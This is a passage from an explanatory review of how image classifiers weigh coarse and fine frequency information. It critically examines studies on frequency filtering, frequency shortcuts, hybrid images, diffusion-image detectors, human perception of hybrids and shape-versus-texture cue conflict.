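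Wang and colleagues also tested whether any division into a strong and a weak part would produce the same effect. They used singular value decomposition, which expresses an image as a sum of simple layers ordered by strength, and treated up to 20 of the 28 layers as the weak part. On MNIST, they found no digit that a network classified correctly from the weak part and wrongly from the strong part. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, they found far fewer such images than with the frequency split. The fine detail therefore seems to carry a signal that other weak parts of an image lack.

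They attribute the signal to how people label datasets. People label what they see, but in a finite dataset, detail they overlook can still correlate with the labels. Training a network to reduce its errors does not discourage it from using that detail. Wang stresses in his article that the team does not claim networks have a natural bias toward high frequencies, only that training does not push them to learn low frequencies alone. This matches the two-cue illustration in the previous section, where training fixed the sum of the two weights but not how that sum was divided between them.

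The paper draws a formal conclusion from the examples. If people give an image x and its low-frequency component the same label but the network does not, the network must misclassify either x or some image at least as close to x as that component is. This almost restates the observation, because the low-frequency component is itself one of those images. It does not show that much smaller changes would also fool the network.

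### Training on one component

To find out how much each component can teach a network, Wang and colleagues trained new copies of ResNet-18 on only one of them and tested the copies on whole, unfiltered pictures:

| Cutoff radius | Test accuracy after training on low frequencies | Test accuracy after training on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 62% | 20% |
| 8 | 72% | 9% |
| 12 | 75% | 10% |
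| 16 | 77% | 13% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that low frequencies are much more "generalizable" and that this is why a network learns them first. But the test uses whole pictures, which favours low frequencies. At r = 12, a network trained on the low-frequency components is tested on nearly the same kind of picture it was trained on. A network trained on the high-frequency components is tested on pictures dominated by coarse content it has never seen. Its score of 10 per cent, no better than guessing, shows that it cannot classify whole pictures, but the fine detail may still carry information about the class.

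The training scores do not settle this either, because networks can memorise their training images. The network trained on high frequencies at r = 12 reached 98 per cent accuracy on its training images. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the training images random labels, and ResNet-18 still learned them, although it needed 300 passes through the data instead of 100.

That experiment also tested the networks on low-frequency components of the training images as training progressed. The network trained on true labels classified about 40 per cent of the r = 4 components correctly after one pass through the training data, while the one trained on random labels barely learned to classify them. This is some evidence that coarse layout helps early in training when the labels describe real objects, at least on CIFAR-10.

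Ordinary training choices affected how well networks classified the high-frequency components. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, markedly raised accuracy on them. Wang and colleagues suggest that it does so by amplifying fine detail, which has small pixel values. Mix-up, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, also increased the use of high frequencies, while larger training batches reduced it. Two networks with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs can therefore differ in how much fine detail they use.

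### Every band carries information about the class

In *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) avoided the mismatch between training and test pictures by filtering both in the same way. They filtered ImageNet photographs 224 pixels wide and trained MobileNetV1, a small convolutional network, from scratch on each filtered version.

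Each band was 15 cycles per image wide. In every band up to 120, the retrained network named the right class out of 1,000 more than half the time. Accuracy was 58.6 per cent for 0 to 15, peaked at 59.8 per cent for 30 to 45, and fell to 52.8 per cent for 105 to 120. A network trained on the full photographs scores about 73 per cent. People struggle to recognise pictures limited to such narrow bands.

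Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is "no essential difference" between the bands. This is true of their accuracies, but bands of equal width contain different numbers of patterns. Rings farther from the centre of the spectrum contain more, so the band from 90 to 105 has 13 times as many patterns as the band from 0 to 15. The lowest band reaches a similar accuracy with far fewer patterns, though each is usually much stronger in a photograph.

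The bands also carry overlapping information. A network retrained on frequencies up to 10 was right on 52.0 per cent of test photographs, and one retrained on frequencies above 10 was right on 72.1 per cent. These figures add up to 124.1, so both networks must have been right on at least 24 per cent of the photographs, and probably on many more. Zhang and colleagues found the same redundancy within classes, most of which were easy in every band or hard in every band. Coarse and fine cues thus often agree in ImageNet, and when they agree, training does not determine how much weight a network gives to each.

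Retraining measures the information available in a frequency band. It doesn't show which frequencies an ordinary network uses, because a network trained on whole photographs may ignore most of that information.

### Filtered pictures are unfamiliar

The obvious way to measure what an ordinary network uses is to give it filtered pictures without retraining. Zhang and colleagues did this too, and its scores were far below those of the retrained networks:

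| Frequencies kept | Standard network | Network retrained on those frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 65 | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| 0 to 25 | 29.3% | 66.5% |
| 0 to 10 | 4.6% | 52.0% |
| Above 10 | 39.4% | 72.1% |
| Above 25 | 4.3% | 70.6% |
| Above 65 | 0.4% | 65.2% |
| 30 to 45 | 0.3% | 59.8% |

When photographs keep only the frequencies up to 10, the standard network classifies fewer than one in twenty correctly, although those frequencies contain enough information to classify more than half. Missing information therefore does not explain most of its errors. The network either never learned to use the low frequencies without the higher ones or cannot use them when the rest of the picture is abnormal.

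Filtering changes more than the cue the experimenter wants to remove. Removing all frequencies above a hard cutoff makes a photograph smoother than anything in the training set and leaves faint ripples beside sharp edges. Keeping only the high frequencies removes the photograph's average brightness along with its coarse layout. In the two-cue illustration, setting f to zero deleted the fine cue without affecting the coarse one. In a real network, many units respond to combinations of coarse and fine content, so deleting one can also disable the response to the other.

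This makes it hard to compare the importance of two bands. The standard network loses about 34 percentage points without the frequencies up to 10, and about 44 points without those above 25. Each loss reflects both the missing information and the strangeness of the resulting picture, and accuracy alone does not separate them. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about low frequencies. Networks retrained without low frequencies do well, so the researchers attribute the standard network's collapse to its bias and to the change in the images, not to a lack of useful high-frequency content.

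The objection applies equally to the eight CIFAR-10 pictures. A person sees almost no difference between the whole picture and its low-frequency component, but the network's output may change greatly when fine detail is missing. A wrong answer on the low-frequency component therefore does not prove that the coarse layout supported the wrong class in the original.

Retraining a network on filtered images makes such images familiar, but it produces a different network that has learned to rely on whatever the filter left. Researchers can also mask a band with noise instead of removing it, as the section on training describes. Noise is unfamiliar to the network too, but researchers can vary its strength gradually.

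### The spiders

Zhang and colleagues claim that when low-frequency and high-frequency features conflict, the high-frequency ones dominate. Their main example from unmodified photographs is ImageNet classes 72 to 77, which are different kinds of spider. In the usual numbering, class 73 is the barn spider.

Zhang and colleagues started with only the lowest frequencies of a spider photograph and gradually added higher ones, recording the network's confidence at each step. They tested example photographs from each class on two networks, MobileNetV3-Large and a transformer called Swin-T. The networks always answered class 73 at low frequencies, then switched to the correct class as higher frequencies were added. Zhang and colleagues infer that all the spiders share low-frequency features that belong to class 73, and that the high-frequency features override them.

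The fine detail changes the answer, but it may not contradict the coarse layout. A blurred spider could be any of the six kinds, and a network that has to pick one will pick whichever scores slightly higher. Suppose the coarse layout gives the barn spider a logit of 6, each of the other five spiders a logit of 5, and every other class a logit too low to matter. The network predicts "barn spider" with a confidence of only 0.35. If fine detail then adds 4 to the logit for black widow, the network predicts "black widow" with a confidence of 0.89. The coarse layout still supplied more than half of the winning logit and ruled out everything that is not a spider.

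In that example, the coarse evidence indicates a spider and the fine evidence indicates which kind, so they agree. They would contradict each other only if the coarse layout supported a class incompatible with the detail, such as a truck with the markings of a black widow. Confidence curves could help distinguish an ambiguous outline from a contradiction. Low confidence in class 73, with the remaining probability spread over the other spiders, would suggest an ambiguous outline. High confidence in class 73 would be harder to explain that way, though softmax can turn a modest logit advantage into high confidence, and the blurred pictures are also unfamiliar to the classifier.

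Zhang and colleagues also noticed that accuracy on some classes falls as higher frequencies are added, especially when several classes share the same low-frequency features. They treat this as further evidence of conflict between the frequency bands. But accuracy would also fall this way if the network simply had a default answer for blurred images. Suppose there are six spider classes and the network labels every blurred spider a barn spider. It scores 100 per cent on barn spiders and 0 on the other five. If adding detail brings it to 75 per cent on all six, its accuracy on barn spiders drops by 25 points, while its average rises from 17 to 75 per cent.

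The same caution applies to their finding that MobileNetV3-Large exceeds 70 per cent accuracy on 115 classes using frequencies up to 30. A class can score well on blurred pictures because its outline is distinctive, or because the network also assigns that label to many blurred pictures of other things. Distinguishing these explanations also requires knowing how often the network assigns the label wrongly.

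Their broader account is that a network first tries to decide from low frequencies and turns to higher ones when it cannot. The experiment adds frequencies in that order, but the network does not wait for them. It receives all the frequencies of a photograph at once and computes its answer in a single pass. The results show how the answer depends on the cutoff, which is a property of the filtered inputs. (Zhang and colleagues also support their dominance claim with attacks on separate frequency bands, which belong to the section on adversarial perturbations.)

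### Frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that a network uses to recognise a particular class and that can pull pictures of other classes to the same label. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind the CIFAR-10 study, developed a test for such sets in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*

The first experiments used artificial images 32 pixels wide, made from four frequency bands. In each of four datasets, a single class contained frequencies from only one band. ResNet-18 learned that class first every time, even when its band was the highest. Networks therefore start with whatever separates the classes most easily, which is not always the low frequencies.

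For photographs, the group compared how strongly each frequency appears in different classes. If E_c(u, v) is the average size of the Fourier number F(u, v) over all images of class c, the score for that class at that frequency is

$$\mathrm{ADCS}_c(u,v)=\sum_{c'\neq c}\mathrm{sign}\bigl(E_c(u,v)-E_{c'}(u,v)\bigr)$$

The sign function gives +1 when class c has more of that frequency than the other class and −1 when it has less. With ten classes, the score runs from −9 to 9. In ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, zebra images had unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and hummingbird images were weak at almost every frequency. ResNet-18 learned to recognise both classes early in training.

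To find a shortcut, the group removed one frequency at a time from the test images of a class and measured how much the network's loss increased. They ranked the frequencies by this increase and kept the top 5 per cent. Then they filtered the test images of all ten classes to keep only those frequencies. If the network still recognised the original class and also gave that class's label to many images from other classes, they counted those frequencies as a shortcut.

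| Network | Class whose frequencies remain | Images of that class given its label | Images of other classes given that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Zebra | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 | Container ship | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | Airliner | 54% | 22% |
| VGG-16 | Container ship | 70% | 42% |
| ResNet-18 trained on stylised images | Siamese cat | 98% | 55% |

On the unfiltered photographs, the figures in the last column would be between 0.2 and 1.3 per cent. The percentages imply 50 test images per class, so ResNet-18 gave the label "container ship" to 27 of the 50 container ships and to 85 of the 450 other pictures. About three-quarters of its "container ship" answers were wrong.

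The shortcuts depended on the training images and the choice of network. Training on stylised images, in which another picture's texture replaces the original, nearly removed the zebra shortcut but created the one for Siamese cats. AutoAugment, which applies automatically chosen alterations to the training images, weakened the zebra and ship shortcuts. AugMix, which blends several altered versions of an image, weakened the zebra shortcut but strengthened the ship one. ResNet-50, a larger network than ResNet-18, had a weaker zebra shortcut but acquired one for airliners.

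Shortcuts can also carry over between networks. The group took the frequencies it had found for the ResNet-18 trained on stylised images and tested them on ViT-B, a transformer it had trained separately. ViT-B labelled 92 per cent of the filtered images of container ships correctly, but it also labelled 25 per cent of the other images as container ships. The group concludes that the shortcuts come largely from the data.

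Pictures stripped of 95 per cent of their frequencies are at least as unfamiliar to a network as blurred ones, and it might label many unfamiliar pictures "container ship" whichever frequencies remain. The reported rates cover only the class whose frequencies the researchers kept, so they do not show how often the same network gives that label to pictures filtered to the frequencies chosen for wagons, or to a random 5 per cent. A default label cannot explain all the results, however, because ResNet-18 gave the zebra label to 80 per cent of the filtered zebras and only 12 per cent of the other pictures. The remaining frequencies therefore still helped it distinguish zebras.

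Ranking frequencies by removing them one at a time misses those that duplicate each other, because the network can use one when the other is removed. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such duplication is common, so the top 5 per cent may leave out frequencies that matter a great deal as a group.

Testing single frequencies is also slow, because a photograph 224 pixels wide has tens of thousands of them and the full ImageNet has 1,000 classes. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) extends the search to that scale with a method called HFSS, which samples subsets of frequencies in patches and tracks the lowest loss found. Its supplement compares ten settings on CIFAR-10 to balance speed against success in finding shortcuts. HFSS can miss a network's shortcuts because it tests only a sample of the possible subsets.

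### Do shortcuts matter outside filtered pictures?

To test this, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues collected unfiltered pictures in seven styles, including cartoons, paintings and sculptures. The new classes only resembled the old ones. Horses replaced zebras, for instance, which kept the shape but removed the stripes. ResNet-18 labelled only 3 per cent of the horses as zebras, which the group counted as a failure to generalise from shape. But horses are not zebras, so it is sensible for a network to require stripes before it assigns that label.

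They also argue that shortcuts can make a network look better than it is when the new pictures contain the same feature. Their evidence is that fishing vessels and tabby cats, the classes that replaced container ships and Siamese cats, scored above average. Fishing vessels did so in five of the six networks, but tabby cats did so only in the network trained on stylised images, and by less than half a percentage point. ResNet-18 gave 27 per cent of the tabby cats the expected label, against an average of 37 per cent across all ten classes.

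One example provides confidence scores for a picture with mixed evidence. The group showed a network a person in zebra-patterned clothes, a horse, and blends of the two:

| Picture | Confidence in "zebra" | Confidence in "ox" |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra-patterned clothes | 99.84% | 0% |
| 40% clothes, 60% horse | 97.26% | 0.74% |
| 20% clothes, 80% horse | 21.23% | 23.87% |
| Horse | 2.11% | 93.73% |

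Labeling a person in striped clothes "zebra" is a confident mistake, but the network had no class for people or horses, so it could not have labeled the person or the horse correctly. Softmax forced it to divide all its probability among ten wrong classes.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues take the blends as evidence that the network relies on texture and almost ignores shape. The result for the clothes alone supports this, since that picture contains stripes and no animal. The blends are less clear evidence, because a horse with stripes looks like a zebra, and a network that used both shape and texture could reasonably classify it as one. The network is nearly certain at 40 per cent clothes but not confident in either animal at 20 per cent, so its confidence depends on how strong the stripes are. The blends also mix the two pictures at every frequency, so they cannot show whether the network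 would follow coarse or fine detail if each came from a different picture.

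## What hybrid images of two classes show

A hybrid image combines the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another, so an experimenter can count how often a network predicts the class of each picture. The counts depend on how much weight the network gives each band and how much recognisable content the experimenter put into it.

### Moving the cutoff

Borji collected ten web photographs of each of ten fruits that are ImageNet classes, such as bananas, figs and strawberries. He combined each photograph with every photograph of the other nine fruits, using it once as the coarse half and once as the fine half, at each of seven cutoffs. This gave 100 hybrids per cutoff for each of the 90 ordered pairs of fruits, or 63,000 in total. He ran them through five convolutional networks (GoogLeNet, AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50) and the transformer DeiT, all trained on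 ImageNet.

The networks named the fruit in the coarse half more often at the lowest cutoff settings and the fruit in the fine half more often at the highest. For almost every pair of fruits, the two naming rates crossed at a setting in between. Orange and lemon were among the few exceptions.

The 63,000 hybrids come from only 100 photographs, each used in 1,260 hybrids. Borji does not report how often the networks recognised the original photographs. A few photographs that were hard to recognise could shift the curves for individual pairs, but they could not produce the overall crossing, because every photograph supplies the coarse half as often as the fine half. Borji also writes that the transformer outperformed the convolutional networks. Since each hybrid has two right answers, this presumably means that the transformer named either of the two fruits more often.

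### What the cutoff numbers mean

Borji's cutoff settings run from 1 to 19, and he gives no unit. If they are frequencies, the direction of his result looks wrong. Raising the cutoff frequency moves detail from the fine half of the hybrid into the coarse half, so classifiers should choose the coarse half's class more often at high settings, but Borji found that they chose it less often.

The result makes sense if the numbers are the widths of a Gaussian blur in pixels, because a wider blur has a lower cutoff frequency. When Geng and colleagues varied the blur width in their hybrids, a smaller width made the coarse subject more prominent, as in Borji's curves. Teaching material on hybrid images also mixes the terms for blur width and cutoff frequency. The project instructions for the course *Introduction to Computer Vision* call the blur's free parameter the "cutoff frequency", and the blur's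 standard deviation sets the cutoff, according to a student's project page at Brown University. This reading is an inference that Borji's paper does not confirm.

The conversion is simple. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the strength of a pattern with f cycles per pixel by

$$A(f)=e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels halves the amplitude of an image's frequency components at f = 0.187/σ cycles per pixel. In an image 224 pixels wide, this cutoff is about 42/σ cycles per image, which gives 42 at σ = 1, 10.5 at σ = 4, and 2.2 at σ = 19.

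The band-removal results in the previous section offer a rough check. Zhang and colleagues' standard network recognised more photographs from low frequencies than from high ones when the cutoff was 25 cycles, but fewer when it was 10. If the same held for hybrids, the network would switch from the low-frequency image's class to the high-frequency image's class at a cutoff between 25 and 10 cycles, which corresponds to a blur width between 1.7 and 4.2 pixels. This agrees only approximately with Borji's remark that the switch comes early, at low settings, because his filter and networks were different.

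If the settings are blur widths, the hybrids at both ends of the range contain little conflict. At 1, the coarse half is a slightly soft photograph and the fine half adds only faint edges. At 19, the coarse half is a few smudges, and nearly everything recognisable comes from the fine half. Any network that can use both bands should switch from one fruit to the other somewhere between these settings. Where it switches would be more informative than whether it does, because two networks that switch at different settings on the same hybrids must weigh the bands differently. Borji does not compare where networks switch.

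### Certainty at the crossing

The two curves count a network's answers, not its confidence, so they don't establish Borji's claim that a model is "least certain" where they cross. Suppose that at the crossing a network names the coarse fruit on 50 of 100 hybrids and the fine fruit on the other 50. The curves would look the same whether its confidence was 0.51 or 0.99 on every picture.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how much the gap between the two logits varies from picture to picture. Suppose that only the two fruits have logits large enough to affect the confidence, and that the gap is normally distributed around zero at the crossing. A confidence above 0.9 requires a gap of more than 2.2 in either direction. If the gap has a standard deviation of 1, about 3 per cent of the hybrids reach that confidence. If it has a standard deviation of 6, about 71 per cent do, though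 the answers still split evenly between the two fruits.

Borji's claim could still be true on average. If changing the cutoff moves the centre of the bell curve from 0 to 12 while the standard deviation stays at 6, the share of hybrids with a confidence above 0.9 rises from 71 to 96 per cent. Average confidence is then lowest at the crossing, but most individual answers there are still confident, so a user who sees only one hybrid would usually get no warning from the score.

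Borji also counted how often each fruit appeared among a network's five highest-scoring classes. If both appeared for the same image, that would show that some evidence for each had reached the output. But he counted the fruits separately, so the curves do not show how often this happened.

Geng and colleagues give scores for individual hybrids, but these are not confidences. They used CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text description, on eight of Oliva and colleagues' original hybrids. The average score was 0.261 for the coarse subject and 0.272 for the fine one. They blurred each hybrid by several amounts and kept the best score for each description, so a hybrid's two scores may come from different versions of it. The scores indicate how well each subject can be made to show, but not which one a classifier would choose.

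### One mixture, two models

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, used a single mixture instead of a range of cutoffs. They randomly paired ImageNet photographs with different labels from 16 broad categories, such as airplane, bear and clock. They converted the photographs to grey, cropped them to 224 × 224 pixels, and combined 30 per cent of the low-frequency components of one with 70 per cent of the high-frequency components of the other. This produced 1,200 hybrids, which they call the frequency-cue-conflict set.

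They tested two vision-language models. The prompt asked "Which option best describes the image?" and listed the 16 categories as lettered options. They also had a language model write and revise prompts automatically, to push the low-frequency bias as high or as low as possible:

| Model | Low-frequency bias, neutral prompt | Prompt found to raise it | Prompt found to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
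| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 34.5% | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 52.4% | 54.5% | 48.7% |

Prompt wording made little difference. The largest change was 4.1 percentage points, and only the rise for InternVL and the fall for LLaVA were statistically significant.

Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that LLaVA balances the two cues almost perfectly, while InternVL is biased toward high frequencies. LLaVA's low-frequency bias of 52.4 per cent is hard to distinguish from an even split, since the sampling error would be about 3 points either way even if all 1,200 answers had named one of the two source categories. But a model that picked letters at random would also score about 50 per cent, so a score near that level is not enough to show that a model used both cues.

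The mixing ratio could also have affected these figures, but how much depends on what "30 per cent" means, which the paper does not define. It could mean the lowest 30 per cent of the frequency range, which puts the cutoff at about 34 cycles per image. It could mean the lowest-frequency 30 per cent of the Fourier coefficients, which fill a circle with a radius of about 69 cycles per image. Or it could be a weight, making the hybrid 0.3 times the low-frequency component plus 0.7 times the high-frequency component.

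With a cutoff at 34 or 69 cycles, the hybrid image probably favours the coarse picture, because Zhang and colleagues' standard network recognised most photographs from frequencies up to 65 cycles and almost none from higher frequencies. If vision-language models are at all similar, InternVL must be strongly biased towards fine detail, since it classified the hybrids by their fine half about two-thirds of the time.

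If the percentages are strengths, the fine picture is stronger in the mixture. In the two-cue classifier from earlier, the coarse and fine cues each have a weight of 5. The fine cue now contributes 3.5 and the coarse cue 1.5, so the classifier would choose the fine cue's class every time, with 88 per cent confidence, even though it weights both cues equally. InternVL's 34.5 per cent could therefore reflect a strong preference for high frequencies or no preference for them.

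Testing at a single ratio gives one point on a curve like Borji's. LLaVA's even split may only mean that this ratio is near the point where LLaVA switches from one half of the hybrid to the other. At a different ratio, the same model could look strongly biased in either direction. Repeating the test at several ratios would show whether this is so.

The comparison between the models is more reliable. Both classified the same hybrids, so the ratio alone cannot explain the 17.9-point difference. Gavrikov and colleagues note that the smaller model is more balanced, but the models also differ in image encoder and training, so the difference cannot be attributed to size.

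The studies by Borji and by Gavrikov and colleagues show that networks often classify a hybrid according to one of its two component images, but neither reports how confident the networks were on individual hybrids. Gavrikov and colleagues did measure answer confidence on images with conflicting shape and texture, which the section on vision-language models covers.

### Swapping bands between a photograph and its copy

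The hybrids made by Borji and by Gavrikov and colleagues combine two unrelated photographs, whose edges rarely line up. Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* by combining a photograph with a nearly identical copy of itself. They studied detectors that classify images as real photographs or as the output of an image generator. Both halves of their hybrids show the same scene but give conflicting evidence about where the image came from.

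The copies came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Running 40 per cent of this process in reverse on a real photograph partly turned it into noise, which the model then removed. The copy shows the same content but carries subtle traces of the generator. The photographs came from a set of 1,000 everyday scenes, each 512 pixels wide.

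Each detector is a large pretrained image network, such as DINOv3 or MetaCLIP 2, with a linear classifier on top. Cozzolino and colleagues trained the classifiers on 162,000 images from an older version of Stable Diffusion and the same number of real photographs. The detectors score each image from 0 (real) to 1 (generated). For the swap test, they kept only the pairs in which the detector recognised the copy as generated, which was more than half of them.

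They then swapped frequency bands within each pair and varied the cutoff. All three detectors they tested mainly followed the low frequencies. When the low frequencies came from the copy and the high frequencies from the photograph, the score rose quickly with the cutoff and levelled off at 0.25. When the low frequencies came from the photograph, the score fell. Replacing only the copy's frequencies from 0 to 0.05 with the photograph's shifted the decision from "generated" to "real".

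In a separate test, high-frequency traces of a generator also rarely changed the DINOv3 detector's classification. Cozzolino and colleagues passed real photographs through only the generator's autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images and leaves traces mostly in the high frequencies. The share of photographs that the detector correctly classified as real fell only from 97.9 to 95.5 per cent.

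But these detectors may follow the low frequencies because most of the evidence is there. The paper's example spectra show that regeneration especially changes low frequencies, so even a detector equally sensitive to both bands would follow the low one. The swap test shows which band decides the answer for these pairs, which depends on both how strong the traces are in each band and how much weight the detector gives them.

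Resizing may be a simpler explanation for the levelling-off at 0.25. The detectors shrink their input to 224 × 224 pixels, which can hold at most 112 cycles across the width. If the cutoff is in cycles per pixel of the original 512-pixel image, that limit is about 0.22. Swapping frequencies above that would make almost no difference, because shrinking the image removes them before they reach the network. Resizing cannot explain the effect of the lowest frequencies, though, because it preserves them.

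Cozzolino and colleagues contrast these detectors with earlier ones, which rely heavily on high-frequency traces and often fail on images that a social network has resized or compressed. Two classifiers with the same task can therefore depend on opposite ends of the frequency spectrum, so a preference that one classifier shows on hybrids may not hold for others.

The detector scores are closer to a measure of confidence than Borji's counts. But if the curves average the scores of many images, as another plot in the paper does, a value of 0.5 has the same ambiguity as Borji's crossing. It could mean the detector was undecided about every hybrid, or it was certain about all of them and called half real.

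### What people see

Borji concludes that networks perceive hybrids much as people do, but he did not test any people. Psychologists had already found that people's answers about hybrids depend on how long they see the image, which pictures they saw just before, and what they are asked.

The best-known result concerns exposure time. Schyns and Oliva (1994), in *From Blobs to Boundary Edges*, proposed that people recognise a scene by attending first to its coarse layout, for a quick estimate, and then to fine detail, to refine or correct it. Their evidence included the switch described earlier, from the coarse half of a hybrid at 30 milliseconds to the fine half at 150 milliseconds.

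However, participants in the same study who saw only the fine half for 30 milliseconds matched it successfully, so people can see fine detail in that time. *Coarse blobs or fine edges?* (Oliva and Schyns, 1997) followed this up with 15 people. They saw a hybrid for 30 milliseconds, then a mask, and then named an ordinary picture of a scene as fast as they could. They named the scene 25 milliseconds faster than an unrelated one if it had been in the hybrid's coarse half, and 47 milliseconds faster if it had been in the fine half. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, so both halves were available almost at once, and something other than availability must determine which one people report.

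Recent experience is one factor that affects which half of a hybrid people name. Oliva and Schyns divided 24 people into two groups and showed each group six pictures. One group's pictures had a recognisable scene only in the coarse band, and the other group's only in the fine band, with meaningless structure in the remaining band. Without a break, both groups then saw the same hybrids of two real scenes for 135 milliseconds each. The group that had practised on coarse scenes named the coarse half 73 per cent of the time, while the group that had practised on fine scenes named the fine half 72 per cent of the time.

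Six pictures were enough to reverse most people's answers. A figure such as "people choose the coarse half 70 per cent of the time" therefore depends on the experimental procedure as much as on human vision.

People can also give a single answer to a hybrid without noticing that half of the evidence supports another. In the same experiment, 23 of the 24 participants reported seeing only one scene in each picture, and several described the pictures as noisy, as if seen through a dirty window. Oliva and Schyns did not ask participants how confident they were.

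A further experiment with 16 people showed that the visual system still processes the half of a hybrid that people don't notice. Oliva and Schyns mostly used pictures with a recognisable scene only in the coarse band, and mixed in some hybrids of two scenes. They excluded four participants who noticed the double scenes. The other 12 named the coarse half of the hybrids 91 per cent of the time. Yet they named the next picture faster when its coarse band showed the scene from the hybrid's fine half, taking 566 milliseconds on average, against 595 without such a match.

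Fan and colleagues' confusion scores showed that networks can also retain evidence for a class they do not predict. Counting final answers cannot reveal such evidence in either people or networks.

Which band people use also depends on the question they are asked, as the first section described for houses, flowers and faces. In further tests by Rotshtein and colleagues, participants could tell a face's gender more easily from the low band, but could judge whether its expression was positive or negative more easily from the high band. Shorter exposure helped them use the low band. The ignored band interfered more when it suited the task. The difficulty of the decisions was associated with differences between the categories in the statistics of their image features, especially the orientation of lines and edges.

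Networks may likewise favour different bands depending on the classes they have to tell apart. Many of Borji's fruits are round, so their coarse outlines often do little to distinguish them, whereas an airplane and a clock differ clearly even when blurred. A low-frequency bias measured on one set of classes may therefore not apply to another, even with the same network and cutoff.

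## What conflicts of shape and texture show

The best-known test of how image classifiers handle conflicting evidence uses pictures of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) found that people call such a picture a cat, while standard networks usually call it an elephant. Readers can easily mistake "elephant" for a high-frequency answer because writers often equate texture with fine detail and shape with coarse layout.

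### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories such as airplane, bottle, cat and clock. They also collected 48 texture pictures, three per category. The animal textures show skin or fur, and the textures for manufactured objects show many copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified all of these pictures correctly.

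The team then merged the pictures by style transfer, which adjusts an image until a trained network's measurements of its content match those of one picture and its texture statistics match those of another. They made 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture categories were the same.

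Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks classified the same images, and the team mapped their 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the 16 categories. The shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

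where the two numbers count the answers that match the shape and the answers that match the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. AlexNet scored 42.9 per cent, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2.

People's preference for shape was hard to change. Another ten participants still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category. In Oliva and Schyns's experiments with hybrids, by contrast, six practice pictures were enough to reverse which of a hybrid's two images most people named.

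The networks' preference depended on their training images. Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81 per cent on the same cue-conflict images. As in the two-cue illustration, training shifted weight to the cue that still predicted the label.

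The repainting removed most of the useful local evidence. A BagNet that sees only patches of 9 × 9 pixels included the right class in its top five answers for 70 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but only 10 per cent of the repainted ones, even after training on repainted images.

### Answers outside the ratio

As the first section noted, the shape bias leaves out answers that match neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard to recognise for people and networks alike. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, put a number on it. They reran the test with a ResNet-50, on the original images and on altered versions, and reported both the shape bias and the share of images that the formula counts. Multiplying the two gives the share of each kind of answer:

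| Images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.1% | 51.7% | 34.2% | 21.4% |
| Background masked in white | 44.0% | 22.3% | 33.7% | 66.3% |
| Masked, object shrunk to 50% | 50.1% | 7.0% | 42.9% | 87.7% |
| Masked, object shrunk to 25% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 57.3% | 89.1% |

On the original images, ResNet-50 predicted a third category more than twice as often as it predicted the shape category. The shape bias rises slightly from the third row to the fourth, even though the network predicted the shape category for far fewer images.

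Restricting answers to 16 categories also undercounts third-class answers. If a network's top three classes are rabbit, cat and dog, and rabbit is not on the list, the test records "cat". Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, compared the two ways of counting across a range of convolutional networks. With the restricted list, the networks matched the shape on 20 per cent of images and the texture on 30 per cent. With all 1,000 classes available, the figures fell to 4 and 21 per cent, so about three-quarters of the networks' top answers matched neither. ResNet-50's shape bias hardly changed, from 22 per cent with the restricted list to 18 or 19 per cent with the full one, depending on the table in the paper. Shape bias can therefore stay stable even when it is based on a small minority of answers.

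The shape bias also gives no indication of how confident the network was, whichever cue it followed. Geirhos and colleagues print confidences for a single example, the cat with elephant skin:

| Picture | ResNet-50's top three classes |
|---|---|
| Elephant skin alone | Indian elephant 81.4%, indri 10.3%, black swan 8.2% |
| Ordinary cat | Tabby cat 71.1%, grey fox 17.3%, Siamese cat 3.3% |
| Cat with elephant skin | Indian elephant 63.9%, indri 26.4%, black swan 9.6% |

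The conflict lowered the network's confidence in "elephant" by 17.5 percentage points. Almost all of that probability went to the indri, a kind of lemur. The three classes in the bottom row add up to 99.9 per cent, so even allowing for rounding, all the cat classes together got at most about a quarter of a per cent. A user who looked at the top three classes would see some doubt, but nothing to suggest a cat.

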